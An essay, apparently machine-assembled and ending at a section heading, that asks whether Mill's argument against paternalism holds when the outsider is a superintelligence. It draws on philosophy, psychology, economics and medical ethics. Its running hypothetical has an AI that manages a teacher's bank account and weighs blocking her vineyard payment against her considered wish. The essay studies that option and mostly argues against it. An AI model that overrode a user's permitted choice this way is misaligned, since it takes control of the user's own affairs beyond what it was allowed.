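# Does Mill's argument that people know their own interests best hold against a superintelligence?

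## What Mill argued in 1859, and the question a superintelligence raises

John Stuart Mill was a utilitarian philosopher, who judged actions and institutions by their effect on human happiness. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that nobody may force a competent adult to do something merely because it would be good for that adult. One of his reasons was that people know their own lives better, and care about them more, than any outsider does, so outsiders who interfere will usually get it wrong. He was thinking of neighbours, majorities and governments. It is less clear that the argument works when the outsider is an AI that understands people better than they understand themselves.

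Suppose a fifty-year-old schoolteacher decides to sell her flat and put the money into a small vineyard. An AI system manages her bank account and has twenty years of her messages to work from. For several years she and the system have each predicted which of her decisions she would regret, and the system has been right far more often. It now puts the odds at five to one that within three years she will wish she had kept the flat. She has thought about this forecast over a weekend and still means to sell, but the system can refuse the payment for the vineyard.

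Refusing it would be paternalism, which Gerald Dworkin defines by three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without the other's consent, and does so only in the belief that this will improve the other's welfare or promote their interests or values. A bank that froze the payment to protect a lender would not meet the last condition. Szerletics points out in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity* that Mill never used the word "paternalism", though he wrote with distaste of "paternal" government.

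A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, including understanding people. The teacher's system need not be a superintelligence, because it only has to forecast her regrets better than she does. A superintelligence would forecast anyone's regrets better than that person could.

A person's interests, or their good, are whatever makes their life go well for them, and philosophers disagree about what that is. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and freedom from pain count. Mill considered himself a hedonist, though he ranked some pleasures, such as those of the intellect, above any quantity of others. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when people get what they want, whether or not getting it is pleasant. Objective theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people even if they neither want nor enjoy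 them. On all three views, predicting that the teacher will feel regret isn't enough to determine her interests. A hedonist would weigh the pain of regret against the pleasure of her three years among the vines. A desire theorist would have to decide whether what she wants at fifty-three matters more than what she wanted at fifty. An objective theorist would treat the regret as weak evidence at most, since people sometimes regret worthwhile things.

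### The argument in chapter IV

Mill's rule for such cases, which commentators call the liberty principle or the harm principle, permits force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people. The person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". By force he meant legal penalties and also the pressure of hostile public opinion. He expressly declined to rest the rule on abstract right and appealed to utility instead, so he needed facts about what happens when people interfere with one another. Chapter IV of Mill's book supplies them in a few crowded sentences, which come apart into three premises and a conclusion:

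1. **Knowledge premise.** About their own feelings and circumstances, the most ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anybody else's.
2. **Care premise.** Each individual is "the person most interested in his own well-being". A stranger's interest in it is "trifling", and society's is "fractional, and altogether indirect".
3. **General-rule premise.** When society overrules someone's judgment it must act on "general presumptions". These may be false, and even the true ones are as likely as not to misfit the individual case.
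4. **Conclusion.** When the public interferes with purely personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place".

Mill's premise is that people have the *means* to know their own feelings and circumstances better than anyone else does, whether or not they use them. The teacher can recall how she felt during the summers she spent outdoors and the winters she spent marking essays, but she may choose not to consult those memories. The premise also covers only her feelings and circumstances, so it does not make her an authority on soil or the price of wine. A good decision about the vineyard needs both kinds of information, and an outsider who overrules her must decide without much of the information about herself that only she has readily available.

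The teacher is likely to use her knowledge because she cares about the result. Someone who must live with a result has reason to look harder beforehand, notice problems early and fix them. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill gave this more weight than information. He wrote that a government may have every access to facts and hire the best talent in the market, and still not make up for "the one great disadvantage of an inferior interest in the result". He left a gap in the premise by excepting "cases of strong personal attachment". A devoted husband might care about the teacher's future nearly as much as she does. The public, by contrast, often does not consider her good at all. In *On Liberty*, Mill complained that it ignores the pleasure and convenience of the people it censures and considers only its own preferences. He thought majorities were more reliable about duties to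 others, because on those questions they are judging how conduct would affect themselves.

If the general-rule premise is taken literally, the conclusion follows by arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that society's presumption is true. If a true presumption fits the individual case half the time, interference gets the case right with probability *p*/2, which is at most one half, and less if there is any doubt about the presumption. (This ignores cases where a bad rule gives the right answer by luck.) But Mill's "as likely as not" was an unmeasured estimate about officials and moralists who see a life "merely from without". If an outsider's presumption is true nine times in ten and fits nineteen times in twenty, the same calculation gives interference about an 86 per cent chance of being right.

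### Where Mill stopped

Mill confined the rule to people "in the maturity of their faculties". He excluded children, whom he thought adults must protect against their own actions. He also excluded whole societies that he called backward, and thought a despot might legitimately rule them for their improvement. This second exclusion shows how far people who are sure of their own superiority can stretch such an exemption.

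Mill's rule applies to people once they can improve "by conviction or persuasion", however clever their would-be guardian is. Adults therefore don't count as children under the rule just because a superintelligence is far cleverer than they are. The teacher can follow an argument about vineyards, and she would still be able to if a better arguer turned up.

His best-known exception concerns a man about to step onto a bridge that others know to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because the man does not want to fall into the river. The bystander is serving a purpose the man already has. If harm is possible but not certain, Mill held, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others may then only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed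 to think clearly.

Philosophers now discuss the bridge example as a case of soft paternalism. As Dworkin explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a soft paternalist would hold the man back to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe, and would let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows. Szerletics calls the soft reading of Mill orthodox, but reports that some critics think other passages also commit Mill to some hard paternalism.

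The vineyard differs from Mill's bridge in three ways. The system has already warned the teacher, and an assistant that can message her at any hour will nearly always have time to do so. Odds of five to one are also well short of certainty. And even if she were certain to regret the vineyard, she may prefer three years of wine-making followed by regret to never having tried, whereas the man on the bridge doesn't want to fall into the river at all.

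Mill's passage on slavery gives the orthodox reading the most trouble. He would not let people sell themselves into slavery, partly because doing so ends the evidence that their situation suits them. A voluntary choice, he wrote, is evidence that the thing chosen is "desirable, or at least endurable" to the chooser, and people who stay in a situation they could leave keep supplying that evidence. A slave cannot leave, so the sale ends that supply. The sale also destroys the liberty that justified leaving the person alone, and he said nobody can claim in the name of freedom to be "free not to be free". His remedy was mild, since courts would simply treat the contract as void and the person would remain free. He thought these reasons "evidently of far wider application" but did not say how wide.

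*Principles of Political Economy* lists more exceptions to the maxim that individuals judge their own interests best. Infants and the insane cannot judge at all, though Mill objected strongly to factory laws that put women in the same class as children. Other people can judge most things but not education: "The uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation." A government may therefore provide better schooling than the public would ask for, as long as it does not claim a monopoly. Several of the remaining exceptions have little to do with self-knowledge. For example, factory workers might all want a nine-hour day but be unable to get it unless the law binds every one of them. Such a law would carry out their judgment rather than overrule it.

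One exception bears on the teacher's case. Mill withdrew the presumption from anyone who tries to "decide irrevocably now" what will suit them at some distant time. He trusted judgment based on actual experience, above all present experience, but not judgment that people form before the experience and cannot revise after it. His chief examples were lifelong contracts, including marriage. The teacher has never run a vineyard, and if prices climb she may never be able to buy the flat back. So Mill's presumption in her favour is weakest for the sort of choice where a good forecaster of regret would be most useful. His main remedy, however, was that the law should be slow to bind people for ever and ready to release them for good cause. That gives the system a reason to suggest that she let the flat for a year and work a harvest first, but a much weaker reason to freeze her money.

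### Why advice and not force

Mill's rule allowed a good deal of pressure. Others may reason with a person, persuade him, entreat him and press advice on him that he has not asked for, but Mill held that "he himself is the final judge".

Mill's premises explain why he drew the line between advice and force. An adviser offers general knowledge to the one person well placed to check it against her own circumstances. If it doesn't fit, she drops it and has lost a few minutes. Someone who uses force applies the general knowledge whether it fits or not, and prevents her from using what she knows. On Mill's assumptions, advice therefore provides most of what the outsider has to offer with much less risk. He took a similar approach to the sale of poisons. The state may require a warning label, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the product is dangerous, but it may not require a doctor's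 certificate for every purchase, which would always be expensive and sometimes impossible to get. He also expected force to backfire, because people of independent character would deliberately do the opposite.

This defence of advice depends on the person being better than an outsider at telling when a general rule doesn't fit her. If the outsider can tell more reliably, leaving the final decision to her loses some of its advantage.

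Mill also worried that people who make their living by encouraging something, such as the keeper of a gambling-house, give self-interested advice. He saw "considerable force" in the arguments for restricting them but could not decide whether they should be punished. The same worry would apply to a firm that sold vineyard loans and also ran the teacher's AI system.

### What kind of argument it is

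Mill argues that outsiders with the power to overrule people's choices would choose worse than the people themselves. He doesn't claim that people choose well. He lists rashness, obstinacy and self-conceit among their faults and allows that we may rightly think somebody a fool. Because his argument compares two judges, it holds only as long as both are as he describes them. Even if it was true of Victorian magistrates, it could be false of other outsiders.

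In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, David Brink says Mill gave two explicit reasons against paternalism: politicians will abuse the power for their own ends, and even well-meaning rulers will mistake what is good for the citizens. Both are strong reasons to deny a state broad discretion, but neither is an objection to successful paternalism, meaning interference that really does leave the person better off. Brink compares Mill's argument that censorship gets in the way of truth, which gives no reason to stop a censor who suppresses every false belief and no true ones. Many people would still object to successful paternalism because they think individuals have a right to be imprudent in their own affairs. They may be right, but that objection doesn't follow from the three premises.

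Mill's claim that "the odds are" that interference will go wrong also doesn't by itself justify a rule without exceptions. If interference usually does harm, but someone can identify in advance the cases where it helps, then a person who cares about consequences should allow it in those cases. Dworkin makes this point about paternalism in general. A flat ban requires the further premise that nobody can tell the good cases from the bad, or that letting people try would do more harm than good. Mill could reasonably assume as much about Parliament, but a forecaster with a long and checkable record might be able to tell the cases apart.

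Scholars disagree about how much of Mill's position rests on this argument. Mill himself called it "the strongest of all the arguments" against public interference in personal conduct. Piers Norris Turner (2013), in *The absolutism problem in On Liberty*, uses it to explain how Mill could defend an absolute rule when a utilitarian ought to accept exceptions wherever they do good. On what Turner calls the competence view, authority in any field should go to whoever is most likely to decide well, and Mill thought an adult was always the person most likely to decide well about their own good.

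Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, adds parallels from Mill's other writings. Mill left purely local business to local authorities because central government lacks detailed local knowledge. He told a correspondent in 1865 that one civilised country has "no chance of properly understanding" another's internal affairs and so should keep out of them. The same concern for competence led him to propose extra votes for the educated, which suggests that he trusted individuals about their own lives without trusting ordinary judgment in general. Turner thinks Mill could give up the absolute rule given later evidence against self-knowledge. The essay's central case for liberty is a separate argument, based on individuality and self-development, and would still stand.

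Riley (2024), in *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem*, calls Turner's solution perhaps the most plausible so far but rejects it. Riley argues that Mill knew other people are sometimes, perhaps often, better judges of a person's good than that person is. On Riley's reading, Mill still thought the person had a moral right to decide, even badly. Riley argues that this right is compatible with Mill's utilitarianism because the security people feel when their society enforces equal rights is a higher kind of pleasure, which no amount of ordinary benefit from overruling someone could outweigh.

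Turner has the better account of the passage in chapter IV where Mill moves straight from each person's superior means of knowledge to each person's authority over their own concerns. Riley is right that Mill thought onlookers could recognise folly, but this is compatible with Turner's reading if onlookers sometimes judge better than the individual and cannot reliably tell when they do. On Turner's reading, a superintelligence that dependably judged better than the individual would remove the specific ground of the absolute rule, whereas on Riley's the rule would stand however good the superintelligence's judgment.

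### What a superintelligence would threaten

If the knowledge premise is false of the teacher and her system, one objection to blocking the payment is gone, but there is still no reason to block it. Similarly, proof that a surgeon is licensed answers one objection to an operation but doesn't show that the patient needs it or has agreed to it. Anyone who would stop the teacher has to show that stopping her leaves her better off overall, that whoever holds the power will not misuse it, and that she has no right that stands in the way. Mill held that those who recommend interference must make a strong case for it.

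The first of those tasks may also involve more than forecasting. Dworkin observes that if a person's good consists of health, income and length of life, whether interference does more good than harm looks like a question of fact. But if her good includes being respected as someone who makes her own decisions, the interference itself reduces it, and how much that loss matters is partly a question about values.

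The knowledge premise looks the most vulnerable of the three. A superintelligence would still see the teacher from the outside, as Mill's magistrates did, but it might infer her feelings from far more evidence than she can remember. The general-rule premise is also open to challenge, because an outsider with a detailed model of one woman does not have to rely on presumptions about fifty-year-old schoolteachers, although it will have learned much of what it knows about her from other people.

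Mill's fallback argument in *Principles* also looks less secure against a superintelligence. He wrote that a government might be superior in intelligence and knowledge to any single citizen, but must be inferior to all of them together, because it can employ only part of the country's talent. He had no reason to imagine an outsider that surpassed the whole country. The closest he came was a joke in an 1832 article, which Turner quotes, where he wrote that "there may be a wiser government in the moon, perhaps" but asked how anyone was to get at it.

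Greater intelligence does less to undermine the care premise. A superintelligence could know what would make the teacher happy without caring whether she is happy. Mill thought a government's weaker concern for people outweighed its better information. He most feared a state in which intellect is concentrated among the rulers and declines among everyone else. He compared it to the government of sheep by their shepherd, but "without anything like so strong an interest as the shepherd has" in the flock's thriving. He had no reason to ask whether a superintelligence could have that interest, or how the people it governed would find out.

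## Doubts about how well people know their own good, 1873 to 2026

The lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen was one of the best-known utilitarians to attack Mill's knowledge premise. According to Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty*, his reply ran anonymously in the Pall Mall Gazette from November 1872 and came out as a book, *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, in March 1873. Stephen complained that Mill had offered no proof that most adults are "so well acquainted with their own interests", and so ready to pursue them, that compulsion by others could never do them good.

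Mill needed something almost that strong for his rule without exceptions, though not for his claim that interference usually goes wrong. Stephen also doubted people's willpower, since a man may know exactly what is good for him and not do it.

Ninety years later H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, gave up the premise while defending much of the rest of Mill. In *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963), Hart argued against Patrick Devlin, a judge who thought the law could punish private immorality. But Hart accepted laws that protect people from themselves, such as controls on the sale of drugs. He attributed any loss of sympathy for Mill's objections to such laws partly to "a general decline in the belief that individuals know their own interests best". Hart argued that people choose without thinking, chase passing desires and give in to inner compulsion, whereas Mill had credited the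 ordinary adult with the psychology of "a middle-aged man whose desires are relatively fixed".

A decline in a belief isn't evidence that it is false. Pope (2002), who sides with Hart, remarks in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* that Hart gave little argument for his position. Hart's concession also weakens his case against Devlin. If the state may overrule people because they don't know their own good, a moralist can reply that virtue is part of their good and that they don't know that either.

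In 1972 Gerald Dworkin examined how much such doubts prove, and found two arguments in Mill. The first rests on the consequences of interference. Dworkin thought it could establish at most a presumption against paternalism, and a fairly weak one given what is plausible about human psychology. The second rests on the value of choosing for oneself, whatever one chooses. He considered this argument stronger but thought it also permitted some paternalism. People who know they are sometimes irrational, he suggested, might agree in advance to let a government restrain them within limits, as a kind of "social insurance", much as Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders.

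His example of motorcyclists who ride without helmets helps sort the evidence psychologists have gathered since. A rider who thinks crashes are rarer than they are is wrong about a fact. Another may know the odds but have no real idea how he would feel living with a head injury, so he is ignorant of his own future feelings. A third knows both and still prefers to ride without a helmet. He has ranked freedom above safety, and if he is mistaken at all, it is about values. Statistics would help the first rider, and a vivid account from an injured man might help the second. It is much less clear what an outsider could know that would correct the third.

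### What people get wrong about themselves

Most of the evidence concerns feelings. From the 1990s the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert studied how well people forecast their own emotions, and found that people overestimate how strongly and how long events will affect them. Time magazine's examples include people overestimating how happy they will be after winning a prize, starting a romance or taking revenge. In a 1998 study, Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after winning or losing a permanent post. The professors expected a wide gap, but academics who had been through the decision in the previous five years reported much the same happiness whichever way it had gone.

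Other psychologists, led by Linda Levine, argued in 2012 that part of this error comes from the questions. Researchers often ask people to predict how they will feel about an event and later ask how they feel in general, when the event may not be on their minds. Wilson and Gilbert disputed this. But even if they are right, the professors knew which outcome they would prefer and misjudged how much it would affect their happiness. Someone who would recover from losing a job can still have good reason to want to keep it.

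*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) tested whether people predict their own reactions better from information about an experience or from someone else's reaction to it. In the first of two experiments, which collected 25 forecasts, undergraduate women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some read about the man they were going to meet, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The women who knew only the other woman's reaction made more accurate predictions. In the second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would react to another student's evaluation of them, with the same result. Gilbert concluded in the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) that it is better to know how much someone else enjoyed an experience than to know anything about the experience itself.

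This is a problem for Mill's general-rule premise, since a single report from another student was a better guide than a description of the particular event. Participants and independent judges had both expected the description to be more useful, which is also a problem for Dworkin, because his insurance policy depends on people being aware of their weaknesses. However, the events were short, the informants were students much like the participants, and the women made the final predictions themselves. If the schoolteacher who wants a vineyard applied this finding, she would talk to people who had bought one, and the system that manages her account could give her their telephone numbers.

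All these studies test a person's forecast of her feelings against her own later report of them. The researchers therefore assume, as Mill did, that she is a good judge of her feelings while she is having them. Their results support his exception for irrevocable decisions about a distant future, and extend it to ordinary decisions about the next afternoon.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested how well people know their present preferences in an experiment published in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials he used sleight of hand to swap it for the other one. Participants noticed the swap at the time on only about 13 per cent of those trials. On the rest, many fluently explained why they had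 chosen a face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

Choice blindness is closer to ignorance of values than anything in the forecasting research, because these people were mistaken about what they had preferred and why. But a preference between two strangers' faces is weak and matters little to most people. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg extended the method to moral questions, using a trick questionnaire to reverse people's answers. They found that 69 per cent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many then argued for the opposite of what they had just said. People may have settled values and report them carelessly, or they may have no settled values on many questions until somebody asks.

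The most recent of these experiments to appear in a journal concerns whether people know what they will do next, which they might be expected to know without any insight into their emotions. In *Noisy Foresight*, Chakraborty and Kendall (2022) gave participants a dollar, part of which they could withdraw at once at a known rate. The rest stayed in a risky project. When the project's result came in, participants could accept it or take a fallback payment instead. Suppose that money left in the project either triples or shrinks to ten cents on the dollar, and that the fallback is eighty cents. Anyone who wants more money will choose the fallback over either ten cents or fifty, so raising the bad result from ten cents to fifty should not affect the first decision.

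It made a difference to about 60 per cent of participants. People invested less in the two-stage problems than in simple lotteries that Chakraborty and Kendall had designed to match the same problems with the fallback already taken. Yet they nearly always took the better payment in the second stage. About one person in ten often failed to, and Chakraborty and Kendall dropped those people from the analysis. The results best fitted a model in which people expect their future selves to make mistakes, especially when the two payments are close. Even over twenty problems, "there's very little learning," Kendall said in the University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions*, which reported the journal version in May 2026.

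The participants misjudged a plain fact, their own future conduct. Their feelings had little to do with it, and nobody doubts that they preferred more money to less. Strictly speaking, Mill's premise about the *means* of knowledge still holds, because they had watched themselves choose correctly many times but didn't use what they had seen. An outsider with no private information, assuming only that people prefer eighty cents to ten, would have predicted their second decision better than they did. The mistake also made them too cautious. The teacher might similarly dread being stuck with a failing vineyard when anyone who knows her would expect her to sell it in good time, and an outsider who blocked the purchase would then be adding to her error.

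### Nudges and bans

In 2003 the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used findings of this kind to defend "libertarian paternalism". They proposed changing how institutions present choices, for example by enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out, while leaving people free to choose otherwise. They counted a choice as inferior if the chooser would change it given "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and no lack of willpower".

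The philosopher Sarah Conly went further in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argued that if people often fail to get what they want, it is inhumane to let them suffer for it in the name of respect. She defended outright bans, including one on cigarettes, when the ban would work, its benefits would exceed its costs, and the banned thing frustrates people's own long-term goals.

Conly, Thaler and Sunstein all say they want to help people reach their own ends. They therefore need evidence that people make mistakes about facts and feelings. Choice blindness supports their case less than it first seems to, because if a person has no settled preference, the paternalist has no end of hers to serve.

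Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, sets out when nudges, mandates and leaving people alone would each do most for people's welfare. Nudges tend to work better than mandates when people differ, because those whom a nudge doesn't suit can ignore it. The case for mandates is stronger when all or most people make the same error. When people differ, know the facts and are free of bias, it makes sense to leave them alone. These conditions describe populations, because a government has to write one rule for many people. Someone who could tell which particular people were about to make a mistake would not have to choose a single approach for everyone.

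### What a paternalist would have to know

Stephen's question about Mill also applies to the people who want to overrule individuals, because proof that individuals know their own interests badly doesn't show that anyone else knows them better.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument in 1945, in a dispute about socialist planning. He granted that experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but he thought a planner also needs to know "the particular circumstances of time and place", and this knowledge exists only in scattered pieces. A factory manager has a rough sense of how far she could raise production before her workers' morale suffered, but she might not be able to explain it to a ministry. Hayek wrote that others can use what an individual knows only if they leave the decisions to him or make them "with his active cooperation". A system that consulted the teacher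 constantly might therefore get much of her local knowledge without handing her the decision.

Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, used Hayek's argument against Thaler and Sunstein. They begin with a comparison that favours Mill. The economist Joel Waldfogel had asked people to value things they had bought for themselves and things others had given them, mostly clothes, books and CDs. People got between 10 and 18 per cent more value per dollar spent from their own purchases. Siblings, parents and friends all chose worse than the person herself, though they know far more about her than any legislator does. The exceptions were romantic partners and possibly grandparents. Mill had also made an exception for "strong personal attachment", but he was writing about who cares most about a person, not who chooses best for her. People may overvalue their own purchases,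 but Rizzo and Whitman answer that buyers find out fairly quickly what something like a sweater is worth to them.

Their main argument is a list of what a paternalist has to find out before interference can be expected to help. Rizzo and Whitman (2021) extended it to seven items in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, a reply to Sunstein. They had legislators in mind, but the last column below gives a judgment about a different outsider, a system with years of detailed records about one person.

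| What the paternalist must know | Example | Could better data supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| True preferences | A woman plans to save and then spends. Which choice expresses what she wants? | Not by itself |
| Size of each bias | How much too impatient is she? | Only after someone has settled her true preferences |
| Self-correction | A dieter allows herself dessert at weekends, so an apparent lapse is part of the plan | Mostly |
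| Offsetting behaviour | People who drink less sugar may eat more of something else | Yes |
| Effects on self-control | People may restrain themselves less once others do it for them | Yes, but it takes time and experiment |
| Interactions between biases | Overconfidence about a reward can cancel out impatience | Partly |
| Variation between people | Some people undervalue the future and others overvalue it | Yes |

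The strongest objection to ordinary legislation is that people differ. In one American sample that Rizzo and Whitman cite, 29 per cent of people put too much weight on the present in decisions about money, but 37 per cent put too much on the future. A rule that pushed everyone to save more would make things worse for the larger group. Sorting people by income or education would not help much, because people differ more within these groups than between them. But Rizzo and Whitman say that an omniscient planner would write a separate policy for each person, and they object that real planners can't. Their objection is therefore much weaker against an outsider with a good model of each person.

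The first item is harder to resolve. Their example is a person who would rather have $100 in two years than $85 in one, but who takes the $85 once the year has passed. Her choices fit a discount factor of 0.90 between any two consecutive future years, which makes the $100 worth $90 a year earlier, so she plans to wait. Between the present year and the next, her factor is 0.80, so the $100 is worth only $80 to her and she takes the $85. Somebody could make her consistent by holding her to 0.90, 0.80, or any figure in between. With more records of her spending, the two factors could be estimated more exactly, but the records would not show which one is right.

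When a person's patient and impatient preferences conflict, behavioural economists usually side with the patient ones. Rizzo and Whitman ask what justifies this, and quote Sunstein and Thaler's admission that true preferences "do not formally exist" where the arrangement of the options changes what people pick. Sunstein's example of fuel economy also shows how hard it is to identify true preferences. He had suggested that car buyers may overlook savings on fuel, in which case a government mandate could help them. The economists Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel explained the savings to people in vivid terms, such as the number of trips to Hawaii they would pay for, and tested that people had understood. The information had no significant effect on which cars they bought. The buyers may have cared more about features such as legroom, or some other bias may have been at work, and informing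 them did not reveal which.

How far data can help here depends on what makes a life go well. Rizzo and Whitman mostly set that question aside and take the person's own preferences as the standard. A hedonist would not need to choose between the patient and the impatient self, since which policy brings more pleasure is a question of fact, however hard to answer. An observer who goes by preferences also has more evidence than one pair of conflicting choices. Rizzo and Whitman describe a worker who often drinks away his wages on payday, then starts taking a different route home or asks his employer to pay him through the bank. They accept these steps as evidence that he would rather not drink the money. So an observer can sometimes tell which self a person sides with. But the observer learns this from what the man decides about himself, and if he has never taken sides, he may not yet have a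 preference to discover.

Few of their critics deny that the list is long. *Expert Paternalism*, an article in the *Florida Law Review*, replies that experts with similar biases still decide better than laypeople. That may well be true of whether pension funds are solvent, but it doesn't show that experts know which of a stranger's conflicting preferences to favour. Hands (2021), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, accepts Rizzo and Whitman's account of the knowledge problems but draws different conclusions for policy.

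### What outsiders do with the knowledge

Rizzo and Whitman predict that paternalists who lack information about people's preferences will fall back on their own. Grossmann's *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) tested whether outsiders who have that information behave any better.

The participants were students, mainly from Cologne. Each made decisions for a chooser who could have either €15 for certain or a lottery ticket with an 80 per cent chance of paying €20 and otherwise nothing. The outsider knew the odds and could either leave the choice to the chooser or impose one of the options on him.

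In the first experiment, Grossmann varied how much the chooser knew, from nothing to the exact odds, and the 300 outsiders interfered less the more he knew. In the second, 132 of 600 outsiders (22 per cent) overruled a chooser who knew nothing about the odds, but 46 (under 8 per cent) overruled one who knew them. Most people followed Mill's rule for the man at the bridge and left an informed adult alone. When outsiders could tell a chooser the odds, about 80 per cent did. Among those who could both inform and overrule him, those who overruled him were about 30 percentage points less likely to tell him the odds.

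Grossmann then told outsiders what an uninformed chooser would have picked had he known the odds. Grossmann knew this because the chooser had already said what he would do at various odds. An outsider who wished to serve him needed only to impose that option. Of the 600 outsiders, 188 imposed an option. Those 188 were about 25 percentage points more likely to impose the safe €15 if the chooser preferred it, and about 13 points more likely if they preferred it themselves, though the second difference could be due to chance. The sample was also too small to rule out that the two preferences had equal influence.

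To describe this behaviour, Grossmann uses a simple model in which an outsider rates each option by

*W* = *φU* + (1 − *φ*)*V*.

*U* is 1 if the outsider prefers the option and 0 if she doesn't, *V* is the same for the chooser, and *φ* is the weight she gives her own taste. Grossmann estimates *φ* at about one-third, which is enough to do harm if the outsider is unsure what the chooser wants. She then does best by her own standards to impose her favourite option unless she thinks the chance that he shares her taste is below one in four. If she knows for certain what he wants, she should give him that every time, because she gives his taste a weight of two-thirds and her own only one-third. On this model, then, better information would lead a somewhat self-centred outsider to follow the chooser's wishes.

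In their actual decisions, the outsiders sometimes overrode a preference they shared with the chooser. When both preferred the safe €15, the outsider imposed it in 43 of 54 cases. When both preferred the lottery, the outsider imposed it in 12 of 23. In the other 11, the outsiders knew that the chooser wanted the lottery and preferred it themselves, but still gave him the €15. Grossmann suggests that they may have dreaded being responsible if he ended up with nothing. They had not misjudged what he wanted, so a better model of his preferences would not have stopped them.

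## What medicine learned about experts deciding for patients, 1972 to 2026

Doctors know more than their patients, at least about disease. They also see patients one at a time, so much of what Rizzo and Whitman said about legislators doesn't apply to them. For most of the history of medicine, doctors used their knowledge to decide for their patients. In its first code of ethics, in 1847, the American Medical Association told patients to obey their doctors promptly and not to let their own "crude opinions" interfere.

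In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken published a survey of 219 doctors at a Chicago hospital. About nine in ten preferred not to tell cancer patients their diagnosis. Most wanted to preserve hope, and most said their policy came from clinical experience, although doctors who never tell patients the truth cannot learn from experience how patients take it. In a 1950 survey, 89 of 100 cancer patients had said they preferred to know. In a similar survey of doctors in Rochester, New York, in 1979, 97 per cent favoured telling patients. By then treatments had improved, and courts and philosophers had attacked the practice of withholding diagnoses.

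### What a treatment does and what its results are worth

Doctors who hid from a patient that she was dying justified it by saying that they had a duty not to harm her and that the news would harm her. Buchanan (1978), in *Medical Paternalism*, attacked the second claim. The news may well make her miserable, but she may also want time to make a will or end a quarrel with her brother. To judge that the news would harm her on balance, the doctor must compare how the rest of her life would go with and without it. He would need to know her history, her commitments and how she has coped with earlier crises. Buchanan thought a family doctor who was also a close friend might know some of this, but a hospital specialist hardly ever would. Even the friend would still have to decide how much misery the chance to make peace was worth, which medical school doesn't teach.

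In *The Moral Foundations of Professional Ethics* (1980), the philosopher Alan Goldman argued that the doctors' case also assumes that patients put health and long life above everything else. Most people don't live that way. They take dangerous jobs, and as citizens they fight wars and spend public money on many things besides health. Goldman concluded that for most people, running their own lives is a more fundamental value than prolonging them.

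That claim is about what most people want, and sick people sometimes want something else. Lesley Degner and Jeffrey Sloan reported in 1992 that 59 per cent of newly diagnosed cancer patients in their Canadian study wanted doctors to choose the treatment. Among members of the public, 64 per cent thought they would want to choose for themselves if they had cancer. But a patient who asks her doctor to decide is deferring, which means she adopts someone else's judgment because they are more likely to be right. Her doctor isn't overruling her, and she can take the decision back.

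Robert Veatch, a medical ethicist, gave the broadest version of the argument in the 2000 article *Doctor Does Not Know Best*. A doctor who considers only a patient's health cannot say that a treatment is best for him overall, because his good includes more than health. If she considers his whole good, she has to make judgments about his marriage, savings and religion, where she has no expertise. Even within medicine, a patient may have to choose between living longer and suffering less, and medical facts cannot settle which he should prefer.

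Buchanan, Goldman and Veatch all distinguish what a treatment will do from what its results are worth to a particular patient. Groll (2011), in *What Health Care Providers Know*, illustrates the difference with Horace Johnson, a competent forty-year-old with diabetes. Johnson has gangrene in one toe and may die unless a surgeon removes it, but he refuses the operation. If he refuses because he thinks the toe will heal by itself, he and his doctor want the same thing, and medical evidence can show that he is wrong about how to get it. But he might refuse because he would rather die with ten toes than live with nine. A trial can measure how long people live after an amputation, but not whether the extra years are worth a toe. As Groll puts it, people can learn from evidence what to pursue only if they already have some idea of what matters.

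It can be hard to tell which kind of disagreement a doctor is having. Groll's example is a patient who wants a surgeon to remove a healthy leg because he feels it doesn't belong to him. He and the doctor may both say they want him to be as healthy as possible, but they mean different things by health.

But Groll thinks Veatch goes too far. Doctors have no special expertise in what matters in life, but that doesn't make them ignorant of it. Most people would say that dying to keep a little toe is bad for Johnson, and his doctor may know this as well as anyone, though not because she is a doctor. If she knows it, she has good reason to try to change his mind, though Groll agrees that she has no right to operate against his will.

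Doctors can't avoid making value judgments. *Slow Codes are symptomatic of ethically and legally inappropriate CPR policies*, an article about deliberately half-hearted resuscitation, points out that somebody has to judge whether a small chance of success is worth pursuing. When the patient can't take part and has left no instructions, the doctor often has to. *Objective Standards of Medical Judgment* argues that a doctor has no common standard to consult, because people in a modern society hold many different values. If she consults only the patient's values, doing him good becomes the same as doing what he wants. The article says that in practice doctors bring in some of their own values.

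### What the courts required doctors to tell patients

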